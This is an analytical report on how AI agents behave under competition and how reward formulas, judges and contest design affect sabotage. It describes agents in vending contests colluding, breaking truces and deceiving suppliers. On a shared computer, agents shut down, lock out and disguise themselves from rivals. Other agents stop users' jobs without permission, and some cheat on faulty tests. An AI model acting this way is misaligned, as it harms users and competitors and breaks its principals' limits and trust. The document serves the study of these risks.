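GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 each, for less than $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 accused it of manipulation and matched the new price, and GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the management to punish Claude. Claude later offered a truce, but in its written reasoning it planned to keep undercutting on the most profitable products. Claude also left an agreement with Kimi K3 without telling Kimi for a week, and both competitors undercut Kimi during that time.

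Claude also tried to gain control over its rivals. Without being told to, it started a wholesale business and offered them bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, similarly planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on its supplies.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude broke eleven truces across all runs, GPT two and Kimi one. Across six Arena runs, Claude paid $8.54 in customer refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

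Most of this was not sabotage. Futurism reported that in an earlier Arena contest, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel and also deliberately steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. The steering is one of the clearest acts of sabotage in these contests because it raised rivals' costs without improving Claude's own service.

| Act | What it is |
|---|---|
| Steering competitors to expensive suppliers | Sabotage |
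| Asking the management to punish a rival for matching one's own price cut | Attempted sabotage |
| Undercutting after agreeing a minimum price | A broken agreement, followed by ordinary price competition |
| Offering discounts to rivals who follow one's retail prices | Hard bargaining and an attempt to fix prices |
| Agreeing minimum prices or dividing up products | Collusion at customers' expense |
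| Inventing a competing supplier's offer | Deception of suppliers, not rivals |

Press reports confuse Claude Opus 5's single-player and multi-player results. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) give its balance in the multi-player contest as $11,182, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,181.87 as its average over five single-player runs. The figure is therefore not evidence that Claude's broken agreements earned it a record profit or won it the July contest.

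Accounts of the agents' instructions also differ. TechRepublic reports that each model had to make more money than the others. So does *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says winning means maximising one's money balance over time. λ would be positive if the agents were told to beat the others, and zero if they were told to earn as much as possible.

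The agents' behaviour doesn't show whether they want to beat their rivals or only to increase their own profit. Machines on the same street share a limited number of customers, so an agent that cares only about its own profit can still gain by raising a rival's costs, because the rival may have to charge more and lose customers. An agent that cares only about beating its rivals has little reason to fix prices, since a minimum price that raises everyone's profits equally puts nobody ahead. But an agent can also propose a minimum price in order to undercut the rivals who follow it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

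Anthropic found that agents collude on prices even when they aren't rewarded for rank. It placed three to eight agents in a simulated market, where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When there was no private channel, agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

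Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three later models didn't collude in four Arena games in September, though all of them deceived suppliers. This suggests that collusion depends on the models as well as the incentives, although each model also faced different opponents from those in July.

### Incompatible instructions

The most destructive behaviour came from an experiment with no prizes or scores. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared computer, each in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. It did not tell them about each other or the conflict. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for up to four hours each time.

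Agents from every model tested soon acted as if the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They protected their own work, shut down rivals' programs and blocked rivals from accessing the computer. Some disguised their programs as harmless ones or as another agent's work. When one side escalated, the others often did too.

Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised their instructions conflicted and agreed to stop. They often removed their harmful programs, apologised and asked for a person to decide. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, whereas most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

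The more capable models were not always gentler at first. Mythos agents often locked the others out before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce, so a high truce rate does not mean that agents did no damage earlier in the run.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents replaced the fight with a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. This reduced the sabotage, but the agents chose the rules themselves, and the one using the Rust language looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. That agent won, and the others gave up their work even though this meant abandoning their users' instructions.

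This conflict resembles a contest with one winner because one agent's success prevents the others from succeeding. But it began with a mistake in the instructions, which the agents could discover by communicating and a person could correct. Contestants competing for a real prize can gain from sabotage even if they understand each other perfectly.

### How much of the evidence concerns rank?

| Experiment | Likely cause of the harm | Learned or prompted |
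|---|---|---|
| Gathering apples | Scarcity | Learned |
| Flooding a job system | Scarcity | Prompted |
| Earning energy | Unclear, since agents gained nothing from sabotage | Prompted |
| Allocating points | Comparison with a peer | Prompted |
| Secret tools, card game | Rivalry to survive and score | Prompted |
| Secret tools, apple game | Scarcity and rivalry | Prompted |
| Vending machines | Shared customers, and possibly an instruction to beat the others | Prompted |
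| Rewriting a program | Incompatible instructions | Prompted |

Little of this evidence concerns agents that were rewarded for their rank. The point allocations and the card game come closest, but the harm in the point allocations was hypothetical, and the harm in the card game was mostly collusion. The vending contest may have rewarded rank, but the agents also competed for the same customers. The most severe sabotage occurred when agents weren't ranked.

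We can also infer little from this evidence about what agents would learn if training rewarded them for beating others over thousands of attempts. Training did produce sabotage in Gathering, but the motive there came from scarcity. Two other experiments change the competitive incentive more directly: the Hunger Game Debate, in which language models argue under the threat of elimination, and a study of agents learning the video game Pong.

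A clear test would give the same agents the same ways to work and to sabotage, provide enough resources for everyone, and change only λ, the reward for rank. If sabotage rose with λ, that reward would be the likely cause. To run this test in the energy experiment, researchers would add an instruction to finish ahead of the others and let agents sabotage a question without giving up their chance to answer one.

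## Which changes to pay carry over to the rewards of AI agents?

People who train AI agents can change the agents' rewards by editing a formula, without having to pay wages or worry about upsetting staff. Absolute pay and team pay can both be written directly as formulas. Narrowing the gap between prizes, the simplest remedy for people, may have no effect on an agent that can sabotage others without effort.

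### The weight on a rival's result

If an agent's reward is its own result minus λ times its rival's, each unit of damage to the rival's result raises that reward by λ, so the motive to sabotage is proportional to λ. When λ is 0.25, for example, destroying a unit of the rival's output raises the agent's reward a quarter as much as producing a unit of its own.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking*, used a similar reward for agents with any number of competitors:

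(1 − α) × own reward − α × average reward of the others.

Dividing this reward by 1 − α does not change which action is best, and gives a weight of λ = α/(1 − α) on the others' average. An α of 0.2 means a λ of 0.25, and an α of 0.5 means pure rivalry. Wang and colleagues describe agents with an α above 0.5 as caring more about their own rewards than about their competitors', but the formula gives more weight to the competitors' rewards. With two agents and an α of 0.8, a rival's loss counts four times as much as an equal gain of the agent's own. With five agents, damage to one rival counts a quarter as much as with two, because it is averaged over four competitors.

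Setting λ to zero removes only this direct motive, since agents may still fight over scarce resources.

### Rivals and partners in Pong

An early experiment changed λ and almost nothing else. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had two neural networks learn the video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The networks learned from screen images over 12.5 million steps. A player always lost a point for missing the ball, and the researchers varied what the other player received, from a gain of one point to a loss of one point. This amount is λ if a player's result is minus the number of balls it misses.

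| λ | Hits per point played | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

Changing λ alone made the opponents cooperate. With λ at −1, both players sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth, which could keep it in play indefinitely. They also stopped making shots harder to return by bouncing the ball off the walls.

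However, their behaviour did not change in proportion to λ. Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the length of rallies, and Tampuu and colleagues concluded that the learning method was not very sensitive to the size of the reward in that range. Rallies became much longer only when λ fell from −0.5 to −0.75.

The agents with λ at zero learned to avoid serving, because they lost a point for every miss and could never gain one. The game usually restarted only when an agent took a random action. An absolute reward has to include gains for good work as well as penalties for failure.

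Pong cannot show how much sabotage a given λ would cause, because putting the ball out of the opponent's reach is how people normally play the game. The figures are also averages over ten games at each setting, so they give little idea of how a second training run would have turned out. The experiment is still a standard illustration that rewards alone can make agents compete or cooperate in the same environment, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) cites it for this point.

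### Why a smaller prize may change nothing

Prize compression reduces sabotage among people because sabotage takes effort or carries a risk, so a smaller prize makes less of it worthwhile. For an AI agent, sabotage often takes no extra effort and carries no risk. For example, a command that deletes a rival's file may take no more effort than one that saves the agent's own.

Suppose sabotage raises an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, and the loser gets nothing.

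| Prize | Expected reward without sabotage | With free sabotage | With sabotage that costs 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | 78 | 72 |
| 60 | 30 | 39 | 33 |
| 30 | 15 | 19.5 | 13.5 |

If sabotage takes no points off an agent's reward, it is the better choice for any prize above zero. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer made the general point in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) that rescaling a reward does not change which outcomes it favours. But if sabotage takes off 6 points, the agent stops once the prize falls below 40.

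Training can also undo the compression, because many training methods rescale rewards automatically. One of the most common, proximal policy optimization (PPO), scores each action by how much better or worse it turned out than the agent could have expected. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) points out that PPO standardizes these scores within each batch of experience, so multiplying them all by a constant leaves the training signal unchanged. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar step for language models, which puts rewards with different scales on a common scale before training uses them.

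For example, suppose one attempt wins a prize of 120 and another gets nothing. The average is 60, and each attempt is 60 away from it. Subtracting the average and dividing by that distance gives scores of +1 and −1. A prize of 30 gives the same scores.

A trainer can restore the effect of a smaller prize by adding a penalty for each action, as in the last column of the table. Rescaling the total reward does not undo this, because it changes the prize and the penalty by the same factor. If the training method rescaled them separately, the smaller prize would again make no difference. A penalty on every action would also discourage useful work, as the effort involved does for people. Penalizing only sabotage would avoid this, but the trainer would have to detect the sabotage.

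A smaller prize can also reduce sabotage if the agent earns a separate reward for the task and has to choose between the two. Suppose an agent can use its next step either to earn 9 points for useful work or to sabotage its rival, which raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points. With a prize of 120 points, sabotage is worth 18 points, so the agent chooses it. With a prize of 30, sabotage is worth 4.5 points, so the agent works. If the agent has time for both, the task reward does not deter sabotage.

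Lowering λ has the same effect as lowering the prize while keeping the task reward, because the agent's own result keeps its full weight. Suppose an agent can either produce one unit or destroy two of its rival's. It will choose sabotage only when λ is above 0.5, so it would still sabotage if λ were reduced from 1 to 0.6, but would stop if λ were reduced to 0.4. A trainer who sees no improvement after a moderate reduction should therefore not conclude that λ doesn't matter.

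These arguments do not apply when a model only reads about a prize in its instructions. In that case, a smaller prize might still change the model's behaviour by making the situation sound less competitive, much as the word "rival" affected students.

### Four rewards compared

Suppose two agents produce 5 and 4 units, and the first can cut the second's output to 2 without effort. The table shows how that cut would change the first agent's reward under four formulas.

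| First agent's reward | No sabotage | Sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reward, with λ = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | +2 |
| Own output | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Team reward | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 2 = 7 | −2 |
| Difference reward | 9 − 4 = 5 | 7 − 4 = 3 | −2 |

If an agent is rewarded for its own output, sabotaging others doesn't change its reward. A person rewarded this way would avoid sabotage because it takes effort. But if sabotage takes an agent no effort, training will not correct a habit of sabotage that the agent picks up by chance. Even a small penalty for each action would fix this, because sabotage would then lower the agent's reward.

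Under both team reward and difference reward, an agent that sabotages another lowers its own reward. A difference reward is the group's result minus what the result would have been if this agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. Without the first agent, the second would have produced 4, so the calculation subtracts 4 in both columns.

Wolpert and Tumer called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. The reward works because the agent cannot influence the amount subtracted, so anything it does to raise or lower the group's result changes its own reward by exactly the same amount. A relative reward subtracts the rival's output, which the agent can reduce.

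The choice of default does not change how much sabotage lowers an agent's reward, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains. If the default were producing 3 units instead of none, the calculation would subtract 7, and the first agent's reward would be 2 without sabotage and 0 with it, still a difference of 2. The default does affect how easily agents learn, and researchers are still looking for better ones. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes choosing the default from the agent's past experience.

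### Learning from a team's result

Human teams suffer from free riding because the members have to divide the proceeds. Rewards for AI agents are only numbers, so a trainer can give each of the two agents the full 9, which removes this reason to work less.

An agent may still be unable to tell what it contributed. Suppose 100 agents work independently and each agent's output varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The combined output of the other 99 then has a standard deviation of about 10. An agent that finds a way to produce one more unit can hardly notice the improvement in the team's total, and would need about 100 rounds to average the random variation down to the size of its gain. An agent that stops working might not notice the loss either. With a difference reward, the others' output cancels out because it appears in both the actual result and the result subtracted from it.

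Difference rewards therefore favour the same actions as team rewards but make them easier to learn. They also give an idle agent no credit for others' work. If the first agent in the table did nothing, its team reward would be 4 and its difference reward would be 0.

Moghaddasi tested this with eight simulated firefighting agents: four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. The score was how long each part of the map burned, and lower was better. Moghaddasi trained the agents eight times under each of four rewards.

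| Reward | Typical burn score |
|---|---|
| The same team reward for every agent | 26.6% |
| Credit for treating ground on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward, calculated by replaying the fire | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the other rewards in all eight comparisons. Crediting agents for their own activity near the fire helped less, because an agent earned the credit even when a teammate had already treated the same ground or the treatment saved nothing. The agents were not competing, so the experiment is evidence that difference rewards help agents learn, but it doesn't test whether they prevent sabotage.

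### Working out what would have happened

To calculate a difference reward, the trainer needs to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) explains that this requires either the formula that turns actions into results or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Moghaddasi's simulator could replay a moment with the same random gusts of fire, so that luck did not obscure the effect of the agent's action. When the two replays used separate random events, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger.

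Trainers without such a simulator often have a neural network estimate the counterfactual. Moghaddasi's results suggest caution, because four such networks predicted the team's result well but gave individual actions credit 9 to 42 times larger than replay measured. They also ranked the possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A trainer who checked only how well the networks predicted the team's result would have missed both faults.

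Teams of language models can sometimes be returned to an earlier moment more easily, because their work consists of text. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) go back to one message in a team's exchange, replace it with alternatives, and let the team finish each version. Ranking the alternatives by running each four times gave a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough test, close to that test's correlation of 0.73 with itself. A neural network trained on the same data reached only 0.29. A two-agent team trained using these comparisons scored 8.28 percentage points higher on a set of mathematics problems than the stronger of two existing methods.

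*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* instead removes one agent and measures how the joint result changes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit when training language models, puts both methods in the same category.

The method of Chen and colleagues is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the trainer can resample any random events. They offer no guarantee when something relevant is hidden. This seriously limits the method for agents on a shared computer or in a live market, where a saboteur might change a file or a supplier's opinion without leaving a trace in the record.

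### Damage done earlier

A difference reward can miss sabotage if the trainer calculates it one step at a time. Suppose the first agent breaks the second's tool before either has produced anything. In the next round they produce 5 and 2 units instead of 5 and 4. To measure the first agent's contribution to that round, the trainer removes its latest action but leaves the tool broken, so the 2 lost units don't reduce the first agent's reward.

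| How the trainer calculates the counterfactual | Reward with the tool intact | Reward with the tool broken |
|---|---|---|
| Removes only the latest action | 9 − 4 = 5 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Replays events from before the damage | 9 − 4 = 5 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| Removes everything the agent can affect | 9 − 0 = 9 | 7 − 0 = 7 |

With the first method, breaking the tool doesn't lower the saboteur's reward, and could even raise it. If the broken tool also left more material for the first agent, so that it produced 6 units, its reward would rise to 8 − 2 = 6 even though the team's total fell from 9 to 8. Plain team reward would have discouraged this sabotage.

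Castellini and colleagues add up these one-step difference rewards and offer a proof that the subtraction does not bias what agents learn. The proof assumes that an agent's earlier actions cannot change the subtracted amounts. But in the first row of the table, the agent's earlier actions lower the amount from 4 to 2.

Replaying events from before the damage solves the problem, but it requires much more computation and gives luck more time to affect the outcome. Even 256 replays of each action were too few for Moghaddasi to rank an agent's options reliably at the end of a fire. Chen and colleagues do follow each alternative to the final result, so their method would register a message that spoiled a teammate's later work.

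Wolpert and Tumer proved that a difference reward stays aligned with the group's result if the calculation removes everything the agent's action can affect. This needs no replay, as the last row shows. But if every agent can interfere with every other, the calculation removes everyone's output, and the reward becomes an ordinary team reward with all its noise. Difference rewards are therefore most useful where agents have few ways to affect one another, which is also where sabotage is least likely.

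The calculation can also miss harm done within a single step. In the firefighting simulation, an aircraft cannot drop water next to a ground crew. A crew that blocks a drop loses no credit, because the trainer removes only the crew's own treatment of the fire and leaves its position and the blocked drop unchanged. Moghaddasi found that replacing the crew's or aircraft's whole action gave the same credit in 256 sampled cases, so this probably mattered little there. But a saboteur could exploit such an omission.

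### Ranking several answers from one model

Some of the most common training for language models also compares results with each other. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to produce the others. The usual signal for each answer is

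(score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

This is a relative reward. With n answers, an answer's distance from the group average is (n − 1)/n times its distance from the average of the other answers, so λ is effectively 1. With only two answers, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the margin, as in Lazear and Rosen's contest.

GRPO normally creates no opportunity for sabotage, because the model writes each answer separately. One attempt cannot read another, alter it or influence its score. Comparing each attempt with the group average is then as safe as judging a trader against a market index.

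This changes if the attempts share an environment. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task on one computer, and one attempt deletes the other seven's files. Its own score stays the same while the average falls. GRPO reinforces whatever the highest-scoring attempt did, so deletion becomes more likely next time, even though the model as a whole gains nothing because all eight attempts are its own. Using up a shared quota or slowing down the computer would have the same effect.

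Trainers can preserve the comparison by giving each attempt its own copy of the environment. If the task requires several agents to share an environment, trainers can run the whole episode several times and compare each agent's scores across the runs. Harming a rival in one run does not lower the agent's own scores in the others. Whether the agent gains from the harm depends on its reward formula, including λ, and on whether resources are scarce.

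### When nobody feels responsible

A shared goal can leave some problems unsolved even when agents have no rivals. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

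| Model | Change in sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |

The most capable model had the largest gap here, but in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, it had the smallest, at 3 points.

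Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts, tested the complete program less often, and were less likely to fix a problem they noticed. Averaged across models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the difference was only 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, finding and trying to fix problems. The language model that labelled these behaviours had to quote evidence from the transcripts, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. These behaviours explained the gap much less clearly in the news task.

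Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, increased the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points. Adding a written statement of the safety goals brought the increase to about 32 points.

The agents had received narrow assignments and followed them. Their behavior resembles free riding, but they weren't saving themselves any effort, and no version of the experiment changed a reward. A difference reward might not fix this, because an agent that never tests the complete program cannot discover how its part affects the patients.

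### One agent for each user, or one for all

One way to make agents consider every user is to reward each agent for the total. Another is to have a single agent serve everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared using a single agent with using one agent per user in four simulated settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models that was too small for all their jobs.

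| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5, share of best possible value | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that acted at all fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the agents that did act interfered with others. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. No agent was told to finish ahead of the others, so scarcity is a likelier motive than rank. "Sabotage" may be too simple a label, since runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Stopping an unimportant job can free money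 for an important one, though the owner of the stopped job may disagree with that choice.

Separate agents also did worse in the other three settings. In a clinic where urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, Opus 5 succeeded in 70.2% of cases with one agent per patient and 84.6% with a single agent when the information arrived over several calls. In group bookings and food orders, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents.

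Team reward alone doesn't explain these differences. A single agent has, in effect, a shared goal, but it also sees every request and doesn't have to wait for messages. In the food orders and bookings, for example, an agent often committed the group before reading a message that someone had already sent. When agents had to read their messages before checking out, Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of the runs it had failed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this requirement.

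Users can sometimes keep their own agents and still get most of the benefit of a common goal. In the shared-budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead that had no jobs of its own and was told to maximise the total value of the work. Adding a lead improved the Claude teams' results at every size. When the lead also ranked jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than a single agent serving everyone, but teams of 16 did not.

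## Do hidden identities, independent judges and isolation work for AI agents?

An organiser often cannot change how other companies train their AI agents, but can change the setting in which the agents compete. The organiser can hide competitors' identities, use independent judges, impose penalties or keep competitors apart, all without changing the reward. Economists proposed these measures for people, assuming that people may not know who their rivals are, have no stake in contests they don't enter, dislike penalties and find it hard to cooperate at a distance. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

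### A judge for a debate

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge restrains competing language models. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on the same question over several rounds, and each could read everything the others had proposed. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that only one could win, that the loser would disappear from the platform, and that they should put the task first.

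Another language model scored the proposals for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and flattery. In some debates, a fair judge that took no part in the contest commented on the quality of each proposal after every round.

| Task and measure | No competition | Competition | Competition with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays: hostile or boastful language | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
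| Persuasive essays: factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Research proposals: hostile or boastful language | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals: factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Factual search: hostile or boastful language | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual search: correct answers | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The fair judge reduced hostile and boastful language in all three tasks, but it halved the share of correct answers in the search task. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires.

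The judge's fairness may be only part of the reason for the calmer language. A biased judge, which praised its favourites whatever they wrote, also reduced attacks and inflammatory language. But it led to much more flattery, especially from Gemini, Grok and Claude.

In another version, the models voted on which proposal was worst, which also reduced hostile language. But as models dropped out over the rounds, the remaining ones increasingly voted against opponents to protect themselves. These votes are the closest thing to sabotage in the experiment. The scores in the table measure only language, since no model could damage a rival's proposal and some of the criticism may have been deserved.

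The language score for persuasive essays was 1.18 with four models and 0.92 with ten, and Ma and colleagues concluded that group size made no significant difference. But four of the six added models were among the less combative ones, so this was not a clean test of group size. The competitive instructions also introduced a single winner and the threat of removal together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

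### When the contestants are the judges

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests sabotage by judges more directly. It simulates a scientific conference in which 50 language-model agents write papers and review each other's. Reviewers can score a rival's paper two levels below their honest opinion, at a 1% risk of an audit and a temporary ban. In some versions, ten of the agents belong to two alliances of five.

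| Reviewers | Share of opportunities for sabotage taken by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Share taken by Qwen3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the alliances | 12% | 13% |
| In an alliance, counting all its members' papers | 75% | 30% |
| In an alliance, counting only their own papers | 39% | 26% |

An alliance makes sabotage more rewarding. When a reviewer gets an accepted paper rejected, one of the rejected papers takes its place. If there are 70 rejected papers and the reviewer wrote two of them, the reviewer gains 2/70 of an acceptance on average. A member of an alliance that wrote ten of them gains 10/70 for the same risk, because less of the benefit goes to outsiders.

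This does not explain why alliance members sabotaged outsiders more even when they counted only their own papers. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the bias towards one's own group that other researchers have found in language models. The instructions listed sabotage as an option, so the figures don't show how often agents would think of it themselves.

Such loyalty could weaken an impartial mechanism, which stops voters from using their votes to help themselves but not to help their allies. Copies of the same model might favour each other in this way, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

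Assigning reviewers at random helps in a large contest. Suppose each paper has four reviewers, and its author has 19 allies among 9,999 other reviewers. The chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at most 4 × 19 / 9,999, or about 0.8%. But if all the allies ask to review it and the organiser grants each request with 10% probability, the chance is at least 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86%, however many other reviewers there are.

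Models can judge each other quite well when they have nothing to win. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer them all and score each other's answers from 1 to 10. Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers scored them. Showing the models' names raised some scores and lowered others. When the answers always appeared in the same order, the one shown first scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was random.

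The researchers also tested the method on questions with known answers. A model's average score from its peers had a correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy, compared with 0.54 for self-ratings. Ignoring self-ratings and shuffling the answers are therefore simple improvements. They don't stop a model from deliberately marking down a rival, which no model in this study had a reason to do.

### Is a judge from the same family independent?

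Even an AI judge with no stake in a contest may prefer answers that resemble its own.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) asked eight recent models from four companies to answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed it. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because this measure compares how different judges ranked the same answer, a model does not appear biased just because it writes better answers.

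Judges also ranked answers from their own family (models from the same company) 1.27 places higher than other judges did, but this average includes judges ranking their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by never letting a model judge its own text. In four families of older models, candidates received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from other judges.

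Familiarity seems to explain part of this preference. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This statistical association does not prove that familiarity caused the preference.

A judge from the same model family as one contestant is therefore not fully independent. The problem is smaller if all the contestants run on the same model, because any preference for its style helps them all. Otherwise, the organiser could use judges from several families, ideally ones with no model in the contest. Adding a second judge from the same family as the first is less useful. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges with misleading cues, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer, and found that a same-family auditor recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to those cues.

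Contestants may also influence a judge that can read their discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), six models rated the same answers with and without seeing what other agents had said about the question. One judge, Mistral-7B, gave higher ratings when the other agents were all correct and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Four others did the opposite on the same set of questions. A contestant might therefore be able to change a rival's rating by posting a false claim, though it probably couldn't predict in which direction. An organiser can avoid this by showing the judge only the answer.

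### Can an organiser hide who is who?

Removing names is easy, but an agent's writing style can still reveal its identity. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces from a single sample. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

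They were much worse at recognising other companies' models and at naming the exact version. Fable 5.2 named the right model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Knowing the company is enough to identify a rival in a contest between one Claude, one GPT and one Gemini model, but it doesn't help tell apart eight copies of Claude.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) found that older models were poor at recognising their own writing when asked directly. But hiding names does not prevent favouritism, because a judge can prefer a familiar style without identifying the writer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the models' preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

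Disguising a model's writing style has given mixed results. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced judges' preference for their own answers, but removing more of the stylistic differences brought it back. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style altogether by having models judge lists of story requirements that other models had selected from a common pool. The preference disappeared, but it returned when a list was labelled as the judge's own, even if the label was false. Names are therefore still worth hiding, especially when the work itself has little style.

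Hiding who is ahead may be easier with AI agents than with office colleagues. An agent learns about the current contest only through its instructions, messages and tools, which the organiser controls. In Vending-Bench Arena, for example, agents saw their competitors only under pseudonyms. But an agent that can inspect a rival's work or prices may still guess who is doing well. No study appears to have tested whether hiding the standings reduces sabotage among AI agents.

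### What agents learn from each other's successes

Agents in a team often share a record of finished work, which can spread bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. Correct code would fail that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating.

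Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Most of the difference came from one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

| Agents with nothing to copy | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% cheated | 44% cheated |
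| In a team | 6% cheated | 33% cheated |

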